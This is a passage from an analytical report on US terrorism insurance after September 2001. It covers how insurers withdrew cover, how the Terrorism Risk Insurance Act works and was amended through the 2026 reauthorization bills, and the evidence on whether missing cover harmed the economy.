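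A policy limit therefore caps what an insurer pays only if the insurer and the policyholder agree on what counts as one loss. When insurers began selling separate terrorism policies in 2002, they usually set a single limit for the whole policy, however many attacks there were.

### How the cover disappeared

Aviation insurers were the first to withdraw cover. They cancelled airlines' war and terrorism liability cover within days instead of waiting for policies to expire, and governments had to provide guarantees so that airlines could keep flying. Congress passed a rescue package within two weeks of the attacks. For 180 days the American government would pay terrorism losses above $100 million and reimburse airlines for increases in their insurance premiums. The government renewed this arrangement several times, and it was still in force a year after the attacks.

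Reinsurers were the next to withdraw cover. The American Academy of Actuaries (2002) noted that they had borne most of the losses and were largely unregulated. They could therefore exclude terrorism without a regulator's permission as soon as a contract came up for renewal. Most contracts, perhaps 70%, expired on 31 December 2001, and most of the others on 1 April or 1 July. Insurers had asked for a federal pool modelled on Pool Re, but Congress adjourned in December without passing any terrorism insurance law.

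From January 2002, many primary insurers, which sell policies directly to businesses, were covering terrorism without reinsurance. In most states they needed regulators' approval to change their standard policy wording. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts this wording for the industry, first asked every state to let insurers exclude terrorism altogether. Regulators objected and negotiated a narrower exclusion. By 22 February, 45 states had approved it, mainly because regulators feared that insurers without reinsurance would go bankrupt.

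Under the compromise, property policies paid as usual if an attack caused total insured damage of $25 million or less. Above that, they paid nothing, not even the first $25 million. Suppose a bomb broke $40,000 worth of windows in a café. The café's insurer would pay if the total insured damage came to $24 million, but not if it came to $26 million. Damage from related attacks within 72 hours, across most of North America, counted towards the same total.

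Regulators accepted the $25 million threshold because 886 insurers, about 44% of those selling commercial cover, would each risk insolvency if they bore a loss of that size alone. Critics pointed out that even a minor incident in a city centre could exceed the threshold.

California, Florida, Georgia, New York and Texas had not approved the exclusion. They made up more than 35% of the commercial insurance market, but all five exempted large buyers from the rules on policy wording, so withholding approval probably helped small firms more than skyscraper owners.

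Even in the other 45 states, primary insurers generally had to wait for each policy to expire and give 30 to 60 days' notice of the change. Because policies renew throughout the year, businesses could lose cover at different times, and an insurer could go on covering terrorism for up to a year after its reinsurer had stopped. A Prudential Securities survey in July 2002 found that 54% of commercial customers had no terrorism cover and only 14% had full cover.

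### Why workers' compensation was different

Workers' compensation insurers couldn't exclude terrorism because state laws require the insurance to cover injuries at work whatever their cause. Employers in nearly every state must buy it or something equivalent. The insurers had little reinsurance, and regulators resisted higher premiums to reflect terrorism risk.

The law required every workers' compensation policy to cover terrorism, but insurers could still refuse to insure particular employers. To limit their exposure, many cut back on firms with more than 50 workers at one location, since a single bomb could kill or injure them all. Some of these employers had to use residual market plans, which cover firms that ordinary insurers turn down.

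Fire insurers faced a similar constraint in about 30 states, where the law required them to pay for fires regardless of cause. After an explosion, insurers there could refuse to pay for the blast damage but not for the fire that followed. This mattered because fire had caused much of the damage at the World Trade Center.

### What buyers paid

Hillman's testimony includes several prices from before and after the attacks:

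| Buyer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with over 100 East Coast buildings | $300 million of cover per property, including terrorism, for $1 million | The same cover without terrorism for $5 million, plus an offer of $75 million of terrorism cover for $1.125 million |
| Owner of New York office buildings | $500 million of cover | $100 million of cover, including terrorism, for twice the old premium |
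| Operator of a midwestern city's airports | Liability cover | Premium up 280% without war risk, plus an offer of $50 million of war and terrorism cover for $1 million |

The New York owner was paying ten times as much per dollar of cover. The airport operator needed $500 million of war and terrorism cover, ten times what the insurer offered.

GAO couldn't check every case, and the firms with the worst problems had the most reason to come forward. Terrorism risk also explains only part of the change, because commercial insurance prices had been rising before the attacks and the developer's premium quintupled even though the policy excluded terrorism.

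Quotes for standalone terrorism cover varied widely. The lender to a midwestern shopping mall bought $100 million of cover for $750,000, a rate of 0.75%, while the developer's quote worked out at 1.5%. Hartwig reports that rates of 7% to 10% or more were not unusual in early 2002. If a 10% premium reflected only expected losses, insurers would be expecting terrorists to destroy the building about once a decade.

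The cost of capital is a more believable explanation for the highest rates. An insurer that feared one attack could trigger many of its policies had reason to hold nearly a dollar of capital for every dollar of cover. At the 8% return assumed earlier, holding that capital would by itself add almost 8 percentage points to the rate.

### Lost capital or unknown odds?

Insurers might have withdrawn because the attacks had used up their capital, or because they could no longer estimate how likely another attack was. Cummins and Lewis looked for signs of both in the share prices of 43 insurers. For each insurer, they used the previous 250 trading days to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market. They then measured how far the shares departed from that pattern after the attacks, known as the abnormal return.

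These are the average abnormal returns, grouped by the financial strength ratings of the agency A.M. Best:

| Rating | Insurers | First five trading days | Next 26 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A++ | 6 | −2.6% | +7.8% |
| A+ | 17 | −8.4% | +9.3% |
| A | 12 | −7.1% | −0.9% |
| A− | 3 | −5.5% | −8.8% |
| Unrated | 5 | −7.3% | +9.2% |

In the first week, ratings made no statistically significant difference. Afterwards the two strongest groups recovered while the A and A− groups did not, a difference significant at the 1% level. Most of the unrated companies were offshore reinsurers, which tended to have plenty of capital. The group averages are not quite consistent with the 9.6% first-week fall the paper reports for the whole sample, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

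One would expect this if capital had become scarce. An insurer with capital to spare can sell more at the higher prices that follow a huge loss, but a weak one must raise money on poor terms or turn customers away. Customers and reinsurers may also leave a weak insurer because they doubt it will pay claims.

The evidence for uncertainty comes from volatility. The standard deviation of the insurers' abnormal returns nearly doubled in the first week and stayed high over the first 20 trading days, by which time the wider market had calmed. Cummins and Lewis conclude that investors remained unsure about the risk of future attacks. Some of the volatility could instead have come from doubt about the cost of the September 11 attacks, since estimates at the time ranged from about $30 billion to $70 billion.

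The industry's accounts give some evidence about which cause mattered more for terrorism cover, a question share prices can't settle. The surplus (assets minus liabilities) of American property and casualty insurers fell by 11.2% in the first nine months of 2001, to $281.9 billion, according to ISO (2001). More than half of that fall came before July. Insurers then raised $20.5 billion of new capital by the end of the year and $28 billion by mid-July 2002, mostly to sell specialist insurance and reinsurance other than terrorism cover.

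This money brought back less terrorism cover than it should have if lost capital had been the main obstacle. Insurers probably excluded terrorism mainly because they couldn't estimate the odds of another attack and feared one larger than they could pay for. Hartwig estimated that the capital behind the most exposed kinds of commercial insurance after the attacks was as little as $80 billion, about twice the estimated cost of September 11. Losing capital also made insurers less willing to cover a risk they could only guess at.

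### Private cover begins to return

Berkshire Hathaway was among the first insurers to sell terrorism cover again, with tight limits and high premiums. In early 2002 insurers offered at most about $150 million of cover even on the most valuable buildings, often with double the usual deductible. By the middle of the year a buyer could find up to $500 million from several sources, though most insurers offered $100 million to $200 million.

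Take-up was low in 2002 partly because many owners of prominent buildings still couldn't get cover at any price. Other businesses turned it down because it cost too much, because they didn't expect terrorists to attack them, or because they expected the government to help if terrorists did.

Brown and colleagues see the new policies as a sign that a private solution may have been emerging. Cummins and Lewis also expected insurers to adapt to terrorism much as they had to hurricanes, although they thought it was too early to be sure. The private market had had only about a year to recover when President Bush signed a law on 26 November 2002 that cancelled the new exclusions and required insurers to offer terrorism cover with federal support. Nobody found out how far the market would have recovered without that support.

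## The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, 2002 to 2026

In the autumn of 2001, American insurers proposed a federal pool, a mutual company that would collect premiums from its members and rely on the Treasury only as a last resort. The Bush administration feared that the pool would become a permanent monopoly, and proposed instead that the government share losses with insurers for a few years. Congress took that approach in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of November 2002. Insurers pay nothing in advance for the federal guarantee. After an attack, the government pays part of insurers' losses, then recovers some or all of its money through surcharges on commercial insurance.

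Congress initially authorised the programme for three years to give private insurers time to start pricing terrorism risk again. It has since renewed the programme four times, and in 2026 both chambers voted to keep it until 2034.

### The parts of the law

The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) describes the current rules. Insurers that sell eligible commercial insurance, which includes most property and liability cover as well as workers' compensation, must offer terrorism cover on materially the same terms as cover for other causes of loss. The Act doesn't control the price. Customers can decline the cover, except in workers' compensation. Insurers can refuse to insure a risky building, and they can keep exclusions that apply whatever the cause of loss, such as those for nuclear contamination.

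The federal government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an event as an act of terrorism, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The act must be violent or dangerous, do damage in the United States (with exceptions for some aircraft, ships and diplomatic missions), and form part of an effort to coerce the American public or government. It must also cause more than $5 million of property and casualty losses. Acts in a war that Congress has declared don't count, except for workers' compensation. Courts cannot review the Secretary's decision, whereas in Britain a tribunal can overrule the Treasury.

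Even after certification, the government pays nothing until insured losses across the industry pass $200 million in a calendar year. This threshold, called the programme trigger, mostly matters to small insurers. For example, a regional insurer that owes $60 million after an attack that costs the industry $150 million gets no federal help, even if the loss would bankrupt it.

Each insurer also has a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the year before from all eligible insurance. Terrorism premiums have made up only 1% to 2% of that total since 2003. An insurer with $1 billion of eligible premiums therefore collects perhaps $10 million to $20 million a year for terrorism cover and bears the first $200 million of losses, or ten to twenty years' worth of terrorism premiums.

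Above the deductible, the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20%. Unlike Pool Re's guarantee, the program has an annual cap. Once insured losses for the year reach $100 billion, the government and insurers that have met their deductibles stop paying, and the Treasury decides how to divide the available money. If insured losses came to $150 billion, roughly a third would go unpaid.

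### A $700 million loss

Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion in eligible premiums last year and now owes its customers $700 million after a certified attack:

1. The insurer pays the first $200 million, its deductible.
2. The government pays 80% of the remaining $500 million, which is $400 million.
3. The insurer pays the other $100 million, for a total of $300 million.

In 2003 the deductible was 7% and the federal share was 90%. The same insurer would have paid $133 million ($70 million plus $63 million), and the government $567 million.

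How much an insurer bears depends on its size as well as the size of its loss. If it had $5 billion of eligible premium, its deductible would be $1 billion, and it would bear the whole $700 million loss itself. It could buy private reinsurance for any of these amounts.

### How the government gets its money back

Recoupment depends on a figure that the Treasury calculates every year, the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over the previous three years. For 2026 it is $58.7 billion. If insurers' own payments after an attack come to less than this, the Treasury has to recover some or all of what it spent:

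required recoupment = (total insured losses or $58.7 billion, whichever is smaller) − losses that insurers bear

If the result is negative, the required amount is zero. The Treasury must collect 140% of the required amount and may recover the rest of its spending. The first row below is the worked example, treated as the year's only loss. The other rows use made-up splits between insurers and the government, because the real split would depend on which insurers had covered the damaged buildings.

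| Insured losses | Insurers bear | Government pays | Required recoupment | Surcharges at 140% | Optional recoupment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.56 billion | None |
| $20 billion | $12 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion | $11.2 billion | None |
| $80 billion | $45 billion | $35 billion | $13.7 billion | $19.2 billion | $21.3 billion |
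| $100 billion | $60 billion | $40 billion | None | None | $40 billion |

The government therefore collects more than it spent after a moderately large attack, but might recover nothing after the very largest. In effect, the Treasury advances money that policyholders as a group repay, and taxpayers bear a substantial share of the cost only when losses are enormous.

The surcharge applies to every eligible commercial policy, including those of firms that declined terrorism cover. In the second row, the Treasury would have to collect the $11.2 billion by the end of September 2029 if the attack happened in 2026. Spread over three years, that would be a surcharge of about 1.1% on the industry's $327 billion of eligible premiums, or $11 a year on a $1,000 premium.

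The 140% rule also makes the programme look good in federal budget estimates. The Congressional Budget Office expects the House's 2026 extension to add several billion dollars of spending and a larger amount of revenue, reducing the deficit by more than $1 billion (Congressional Record, 2026).

### How Congress changed the terms

| | 2003 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest loss for certification | $5 million | $5 million |
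| Programme trigger | None | $200 million |
| Insurer's deductible | 7% of eligible premium | 20% of eligible premium |
| Federal share above the deductible | 90% | 80% |
| Industry figure for required recoupment | $10 billion | $58.7 billion |
| Surcharges as a share of required recoupment | 100% | 140% |
| Annual cap | $100 billion | $100 billion |

The original law raised the deductible to 15% by 2005. The 2005 extension raised it to 20% by 2007, reduced the federal share to 85%, and introduced the trigger, at $50 million for 2006 and $100 million for 2007. It also removed some kinds of insurance from the programme, including commercial car insurance and professional liability.

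In 2007 Congress extended the programme for seven years and added cover for domestic terrorism. Until then the programme had covered only attacks carried out on behalf of a foreign person or interest, so it wouldn't have covered a repeat of the Oklahoma City bombing.

Congress then missed the deadline for renewing the Act, and the programme expired on 31 December 2014. President Obama signed a renewal twelve days later. In the meantime, exclusions that insurers had filed with state regulators in advance took effect automatically. The Office of Senator Crapo's *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* overstates the effect when it says terrorism cover became "effectively unavailable" in commercial policies nationwide, because workers' compensation insurers still had to cover terrorism and some specialist policies had never depended on the Act. The automatic exclusions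 explain why insurers and property owners now lobby for renewal more than a year ahead. A policy that starts in early 2027 may run into 2028, and its buyer wants to know whether the terrorism cover will last as long as the policy.

The 2015 renewal moved more of the risk to insurers. It raised the trigger by $20 million a year, to $200 million in 2020, and lowered the federal share by one percentage point a year, to 80%. The 2019 renewal kept these terms, extended the programme to the end of 2027, and required the Treasury to report on cover for places of worship.

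Insurers' share of losses has kept growing because their deductibles rise with premiums. The industry-wide figure used to calculate recoupment rose from $48.5 billion in 2024 to $58.7 billion in 2026 without a vote in Congress.

### Certification and the Boston Marathon bombing

The Treasury has never certified an act of terrorism. The hardest case came on 15 April 2013, when two brothers set off bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring hundreds. President Obama called the bombing an act of terror, but the Treasury never formally decided whether to certify it.

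The obstacle was probably the size of the insured loss. Much of the cost was medical care, and health insurance is outside the programme. The property and casualty claims seem to have stayed below the $5 million threshold. In 2021 the Treasury clarified that it also counts losses that customers would bear themselves because of policy exclusions or deductibles, since the test concerns the size of the event. This makes the threshold easier to reach.

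The explosion in Nashville on Christmas Day 2020 damaged dozens of buildings but did not meet the Act's motive requirement. The FBI found no sign that the bomber, who died in the explosion, had wanted to bring about political change.

Certifying the Boston bombing would have brought insurers no federal money, because the losses were far below the trigger, which was then $100 million. It could also have hurt some of the shops near the finish line. A business that turns down terrorism cover usually has a policy that excludes certified acts of terrorism. Without a certification, the exclusion doesn't apply, and the business can claim for its broken windows as usual. Today, certifying an attack that causes between $5 million and $200 million of losses would likewise let insurers refuse some claims but bring them no federal money for the others, unless other attacks that year pushed the total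 over the trigger. A Treasury Secretary therefore has little reason to hurry to certify such an attack.

### The House and Senate bills of 2026

The House bill is meant to shorten the wait. Its sponsor, the Nebraska Republican Mike Flood, told the House that markets react badly to uncertainty and that the present process has no active deadlines. Under the bill's text in the Congressional Record, the Treasury would have to publish a notice within 30 days of starting to consider a certification. It would then have 90 days to decide. If it lacked information, it could extend that deadline to a year after the damage occurred. If it missed the deadline, it could no longer certify the act. According to APPA, which supports the bill, the extension reflects a late change that the Treasury requested to make the timing more flexible.

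These deadlines might not have helped in Boston. They run only from the start of a Treasury review, and the bill doesn't say when a review must begin. The bill also says the Treasury need not issue a final decision on an act it doesn't certify. Shopkeepers would get an answer only if the Treasury opened a review or said that it wasn't considering one, which the bill would allow but not require.

The House bill would also raise the minimum loss for certification to $10 million from 2029. Flood presented this as a way to protect taxpayers and keep pace with inflation. The change would save taxpayers very little, because the trigger already stops federal payments for losses of that size. It would mainly keep more small attacks from being certified, which would help businesses without terrorism cover.

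The U.S. Senate's bill, the *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), is much shorter. As introduced in April, it extends the programme to 2034 and moves the recoupment deadlines to match, but does not change certification.

Neither bill met much opposition. The House Financial Services Committee approved its version by 51 votes to 2 in January (Recamara, *APCIA backs House action on seven-year TRIA reauthorization*, 2026), and the House passed it by 373 to 15 on 29 June. The Senate passed its own bill by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). The two chambers then still had to agree on one text, and the programme was due to expire on 31 December 2027. IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization* describes the Senate version as a clean seven-year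 extension. Its sponsors had also offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill, another possible route into law.

### Who buys the cover and what it costs

In 2003, the programme's first full year, 27% of commercial policies included terrorism cover. By 2006 about 60% did. The latest figures depend heavily on what one counts. These exclude workers' compensation and the captive insurers that companies set up to insure themselves:

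| Share of the market with terrorism cover | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By number of policies | About 80% | 76% |
| By premium | 63% | 56% |
| By property policy limits | 75% | 41% |
| By liability policy limits | 68% | 77% |

The first row gives every policy equal weight, whether it covers a corner shop or a skyscraper, while high-value properties dominate the third. Most businesses still have some terrorism cover, but insurers appear to cover a much smaller share of the most valuable property than in 2018. That share fell by ten percentage points between 2024 and 2025 alone, surprisingly fast for a market with stable prices. A Treasury advisory committee has suggested that some earlier declines reflected business moving between types of insurer. The broker Aon still reports take-up of 60% to 70% among its clients with complex properties.

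Terrorism cover is about as common in large cities as elsewhere. In 2025 the take-up rate by property limits was 50% across 26 large metropolitan areas and 52% in the rest of the country. Places of worship have a higher take-up rate by premium than customers overall, 72% compared with 58%. They also spend a larger share of their total premiums on terrorism cover, about 3.6% compared with 2.2%.

When insurers charge for terrorism cover within an ordinary policy, the charge has recently averaged between 2.3% and 2.8% of the premium. Nearly a third of policies, by premium, include the cover free. In 2025 terrorism cover cost an average of $27 per $1 million as part of a broader policy and $554 as a separate policy under the programme. The midwestern mall's lender paid $7,500 per $1 million in 2002, nearly fourteen times the 2025 average for a separate policy. Some of the fall in price must come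 from two decades without another attack on the scale of September 11, so not all of it is due to the Act.

### Does free reinsurance do harm?

Since 2003 insurers have earned about $77 billion in terrorism premiums, including about $13 billion earned by captive insurers. They have paid the government nothing for its guarantee, unlike Pool Re, which pays the British Treasury every year. Jimi Grande of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, an industry group, praised the backstop for supporting a quarter-century of construction "all at no cost to the taxpayers", as Hemenway (2026) reports in *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*. Claims have cost taxpayers nothing so far, but a promise to pay tens of billions of dollars has value even in years without claims, and a private reinsurer would have charged for it.

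Economists' usual objection to a free guarantee is that it makes risky buildings too cheap to insure. Owners then have less reason to install barriers, hire guards, or put their headquarters somewhere less prominent. Recoupment doesn't fix this, because commercial policyholders generally pay the surcharges, including owners who spend money on security.

For most buildings, though, terrorism premiums are too low to affect such decisions. At the average price within a broader policy, cover for a $100 million office block costs $2,700 a year. A 50% discount for better security would save the owner $1,350, enough to pay a guard for only a short time. Even if the guarantee had cut the price by two-thirds, the same discount on the full price would save only about $4,000. The objection is stronger for landmark buildings with separate terrorism policies, where the same cover costs about $55,000 on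 average and a discount could pay for meaningful security improvements.

Large insurers also have good reason to care about security, since their deductibles can exceed their losses from an entire attack. The objection is strongest for captives, which tend to earn little premium, so their deductibles are small and federal help starts early. In a hypothetical attack on Newark that the Treasury asked insurers to assess, the government would pay about two-thirds of captives' losses and nothing to the larger domestic insurers. A company that owns a captive also decides how well to protect its own buildings, so the subsidy might directly weaken its incentive to protect them. Captives earn only about 5% of eligible premiums, but they seem like the most promising place to start charging for federal cover.

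Critics also argue that the guarantee, like the national pools, crowds out private reinsurance. Reinsurers concentrate on the losses that the government leaves to insurers. Excluding captives, 69% of the terrorism reinsurance in force in 2025 covered insurers' 20% share of losses above their deductibles, and the rest covered losses within the deductibles.

The industry replies that insurers would have less private reinsurance without the guarantee, because the guarantee limits how much any insurer can lose. The Reinsurance Association of America told the Treasury that reinsurers' current participation depends on the programme. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies warned that much higher deductibles would make terrorism cover a "bet the company" risk for all but the largest insurers.

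Private reinsurers could probably take on somewhat more terrorism risk. The best evidence is what happened after Congress tightened the Act's terms. In 2014 the Treasury put private reinsurance capacity for terrorism at $6 billion to $8 billion. In 2023, after the federal share had fallen and the trigger had doubled, insurers other than captives reported $76.6 billion of cover for a single loss. The two figures measure different things, so the market probably hasn't grown tenfold, but the Federal Insurance Office agrees that capacity has expanded and saw no disruption from the tighter terms. Reinsurers might not take on more of the risk from nuclear or chemical attacks, for which they still offer little cover, and two decades of small losses are a poor guide to how they would behave after a huge one.

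In January 2026 the House committee rejected, by 49 votes to 2, an amendment that would have cut the federal share to 70%, raised the trigger to $250 million, shortened the extension to five years, and ordered a study of an annual fee for insurers (Hermann, *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*). The fee deserved more consideration than the rest of the amendment. The government could charge for its guarantee without reducing it, and if the fee varied with risk, insurers would have a reason to reward safer buildings, which a surcharge after an attack can't give them.

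## Did the missing terrorism cover harm the US economy?

When President Bush signed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002, he said it would create jobs. The reasoning was that owners couldn't insure buildings against terrorism, so lenders wouldn't lend, developers couldn't build, and construction workers were left without work. Brown and colleagues quote a spokesperson for the Financial Services Roundtable, a lobby group, who had made the same case a year earlier: "If you can't get insurance, you can't get loans."

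Some of this certainly happened. But the economy had also just been through a recession, and many people feared another attack, so developers would have built less in 2002 even with plenty of insurance.

### Deals that fell through

In February 2002 Hillman described to Congress several cases that GAO had collected. A New York contractor wanted to build a 30-storey apartment building, but its bank required terrorism cover and no insurer would sell it any. The firm normally hired 500 workers for a project of that size. In another case, a lender wanted a buyer to insure a building for $300 million. The only cover available cost $6 million, but the buyer had budgeted $750,000 for all the building's insurance, and the purchase fell through.

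The apartment building fits every step of the argument, but the failed purchase doesn't, because that building already existed and only kept its old owner. An extra $6 million in costs makes a building worth less, which hurts the seller but doesn't put builders out of work. The seller might still have found a buyer by accepting a lower price.

GAO's sources spoke anonymously because they didn't want people to know they lacked cover. Hillman warned that the examples didn't support firm conclusions about the economy. Some of the examples closely resemble cases that Beck (2002), of the Real Estate Board of New York, presented to the same subcommittee that day, so the two lists probably share some sources.

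The Joint Economic Committee's *Economic Perspectives on Terrorism Insurance* (2002), a congressional study, repeats several of GAO's cases and adds larger ones, including a $2 billion project in Las Vegas that was supposed to create 16,000 jobs. These projects may also have had other problems, according to a footnote in the study.

### The $15.5 billion figure

On 1 October 2002 Bush said that more than $15.5 billion of construction projects weren't going forward because developers couldn't get insurance. The Washington Post's *Bush Sets Friday Deadline for Terrorism Insurance Bill* (2002) traces the figure to a survey by the Real Estate Roundtable of its own members. The Roundtable, which represents property owners, developers and lenders, wanted the bill to pass.

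ENR's *Survey* (2002) describes an earlier round, released that September, in which 28 respondents listed more than 200 deals worth $11.5 billion. Other reports, including Buildings' *Too Much Risk?*, give $10.5 billion. The list included both new projects and purchases of existing buildings, some delayed and others cancelled. If the October survey counted deals the same way, Bush was wrong to call all of its deals construction projects. Twenty-one of the 28 respondents had managed to buy some terrorism insurance that year.

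Neither the respondents' job count nor the figure that lobbyists now use is a good measure of the effect on jobs. The respondents said their stalled deals affected 1,520 jobs, or one job for every $7.6 million. That is implausibly few, and they may not have counted jobs for most of the deals. In a letter to the Treasury, the Coalition to Insure Against Terrorism (2026), which represents commercial policyholders, repeats the Roundtable's total and adds that deferred construction led to the loss of 300,000 jobs, a figure it attributes to the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Private construction employed fewer than 7 million people at the time, so this would have been more than 4% of the industry's jobs.

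Mortgage lenders ran their own survey in June 2002. The Mortgage Bankers Association's *More Than $8 Billion In Commercial Property Deals Killed, Delayed Or Changed* (2002) reports that 25 firms blamed the lack of terrorism insurance for killing $3.7 billion of deals since January and delaying or repricing another $4.5 billion. A trade press report, *Mortgage Bankers Assoc Lack of Terror Bill Costs $8.2B* (2002), attributes part of this to the weak economy. Some of these deals may also be in the Roundtable's total, so the two figures can't be added.

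### What lenders did

The evidence is better on whether lenders turned uninsured borrowers away. In its *Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey* (April 2002), the Federal Reserve asked loan officers at 56 large American banks and 21 US branches and agencies of foreign banks about "high profile" property, meaning landmark buildings and their neighbours, stadiums and large shopping malls.

Among American banks that had received applications for such loans since September 11, 90% were rejecting about the same share as before. Nearly three-quarters of American banks required terrorism insurance on fewer than a tenth of these loans. Six banks, which held about 8% of the country's commercial property loans, required it on more than 90%. If an existing borrower couldn't get the cover its loan required, American banks said they would most likely ask for more collateral and accept partial insurance. Foreign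 banks were stricter. Only 60% reported an unchanged rejection rate, and four said they would very likely call in or refuse to renew an existing loan without the required cover.

The rejection rate could have stayed steady even if some borrowers never applied because they expected a refusal. The Fed also asked about demand, and almost 80% of American banks reported little or no fall in loan demand because of insurance. (The Joint Economic Committee says the same survey showed weaker demand at 30% of banks, but that figure is too high for American banks.) Insurers replied, in National Underwriter's *Loans Still Coming Despite Terror Risks* (2002), that developers faced prohibitive prices and would have built more if Congress had acted.

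The survey has two weaknesses. In April 2002 many businesses still had old policies that covered terrorism, so the problem was likely to get worse. The Fed also surveyed only banks, but some of the lenders that pulled back were not banks. GMAC Commercial Holding, which had made $20 billion of loans in 2001, stopped lending on "trophy-type" projects without terrorism insurance. The insurer Mutual of Omaha stopped lending on trophy buildings and on properties near them.

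Bond investors were also nervous. Lenders often bundle commercial mortgages into bonds and sell them, which frees up money for new loans. In late September 2002 Moody's lowered its ratings on $4.5 billion of these bonds, and Fitch downgraded three deals because the buildings weren't fully insured. Hillman also describes investors who refused to buy shares of a $250 million loan on a New York office building, so the original lender was unlikely to finance similar projects.

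The downgrades are more convincing than the industry surveys because rating agencies were judging the risk of particular bonds, not adding up losses to support a campaign. The downgrades support the claim that missing insurance made some loans riskier and more expensive. But the bonds were backed by existing mortgages, so the downgrades are not evidence of whether anyone abandoned plans for a new building.

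### How share prices reacted to the Act

If a lack of insurance was preventing construction and property deals, news that Congress would restore cover should have raised the share prices of builders, property companies and their lenders. Brown and colleagues tested this with 13 events. The first was lawmakers' cool response to the insurers' pool proposal in October 2001, and the last was the signing of the Act on 26 November 2002. Two were setbacks for the bill: the collapse of negotiations in December 2001 and the Republicans' rejection of a Democratic offer in October 2002.

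For each event, they fitted an equation to every company's daily share returns:

company's return = α + β × market return + γ (on days near the event) + random error

Here γ is the abnormal return on each day near the event, the measure that Cummins and Lewis used for insurers' shares after the attacks. Brown and colleagues added up these returns over windows of several days and averaged them across each industry. Because a new law affects every company at once, the random errors tend to move together, and treating them as independent could mean counting one bad week as dozens of separate reactions. Brown and colleagues therefore estimated all the equations for an industry jointly and allowed the errors to be correlated.

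These are the average abnormal returns from five trading days before to five days after two events. The Senate voted on the evening of 19 November, so the first window is centred on the 20th. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Industry | Companies | Senate passage | Signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property-casualty insurers | 71 | −2.95%* | −0.75% |
| Life insurers | 39 | −4.68%* | −5.02%* |
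| Insurance agents and brokers | 25 | −5.35%* | −3.95% |
| Banks | 183 | −2.64%* | −3.25%* |
| Real estate investment trusts | 176 | −3.69%* | −1.92%* |
| Transportation | 102 | −7.08%* | −4.72%* |
| Utilities | 57 | +1.45% | −2.32% |
| Construction | 21 | −2.00% | +5.55% |

The paper's text reports a 5.03% fall for agents and brokers after Senate passage, but its table lists that figure for the whole insurance sector. The two windows share seven trading days, so the columns partly measure the same falls. Utilities did gain 2.39% in a shorter window that ended on 20 November.

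Brown and colleagues offer three explanations for the falls:

- The Act forced property-casualty insurers to offer cover that they had chosen to stop selling.
- Investors may have expected a generous government bailout after any future attack, and the Act replaced that hope with a limited programme.
- Free federal reinsurance may have held back better private solutions.

They add that agents and brokers, who take no underwriting risk, may have lost commission on the higher premiums that insurers would have charged in a private market.

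Several things make it hard to attribute the falls to the Act. House and Senate negotiators had already agreed on the bill in October, and the Senate passed it by 86 votes to 11. The vote can't have surprised investors much, so it is unlikely to have taken 7% off the value of transportation companies. Senators also voted on homeland security legislation that night. Shares in life insurers, which the Act left out, fell further than shares in the property-casualty insurers it directly affected.

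Shares in real estate investment trusts moved in opposite directions after setbacks to the bill. They rose by 3.9% over the eleven-day window when negotiations collapsed in December 2001, as one would expect if investors disliked the bill, but fell by 5.3% after the setback of October 2002. Something other than the bill probably moved the shares on at least one of these occasions.

The construction result matters most for the jobs claim, but it is the least precise. The estimate for Senate passage is based on only 21 companies and is compatible with anything from a fall of about 11% to a rise of about 7%. Brown and colleagues found no sign of the large gains that Bush implied in his speech, but they couldn't rule out a modest benefit.

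They also caution that share prices don't measure economic welfare. Breaking up a price-fixing ring, for instance, hurts the companies' shareholders but helps everyone else. Similarly, if bank shares fell because investors expected smaller bailouts, taxpayers may have gained what shareholders lost.

### Recession, fear and construction jobs

Office and factory construction was already falling in early 2001, before the attacks, and it mostly kept falling until August 2003, when Brown and colleagues' data end. Construction employment levelled off in early 2001 and declined for most of 2002. Neither office construction nor construction employment recovered noticeably after the Act passed. Large buildings take a long time to plan, so nine months of data after the Act may be too short to show a benefit, but a severe insurance shortage should have left a backlog of projects ready to start.

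A shortage of tenants explains much of the slump. In December 2001 the USC Lusk Center's *2002 Real Estate Forecast* predicted a bad year for property because of layoffs, bankruptcies and weak consumer spending. Knowledge at Wharton's *In an Uncertain Economy Real Estate Holds Its Ground* suggests that rents were too low to justify much new building. But it also reports that Glenn Hubbard, then Bush's chief economic adviser, thought the lack of terrorism insurance would discourage new projects.

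Comparing types of building doesn't separate the two causes. The Roundtable's members reported three times as much damage in the office market as in shops or apartments, according to *RER Says Development Losses Total $10.5B* (2002). But a recession would also hit offices hard, because companies that lay off staff need less space. Fear of attack could also have reduced demand for offices, especially in tall buildings, even where the landlord was insured.

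The low demand for cover after the Act required insurers to offer it is more revealing. In a survey of brokers published in March 2003, only 19% of small customers, 22% of medium-sized ones and 29% of large ones were buying terrorism insurance. Some of the others may not have had a chance to reconsider yet, and the share buying it later rose a great deal. Still, if most lenders had been demanding terrorism cover, far more borrowers would have bought it immediately.

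There is therefore good evidence that the missing cover caused economic harm where prominent buildings were concerned, but only weak evidence that it harmed the national economy. In BOMA International's *Terrorism Insurance Survey Reveals Disturbing Trends* (2002), more than a quarter of the building owners and managers who responded couldn't get terrorism cover at any price. Some lenders refused to finance prominent buildings without it, and a few large projects probably stalled as a result. But most banks kept lending much as before, and there is little sign that the shortage noticeably reduced national employment.

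### A forecast of life without the Act

The largest estimates of harm come from *The Economic Effects of Federal Participation in Terrorism Risk* (Hubbard and Deal, 2004). Six insurance and financial industry groups paid for the study, and Hubbard had taken part in the debate over the Act while in government. He and Deal interviewed more than 30 insurers, policyholders, lenders and trade groups, then used a commercial model of the US economy to forecast what would happen if the Act expired at the end of 2005.

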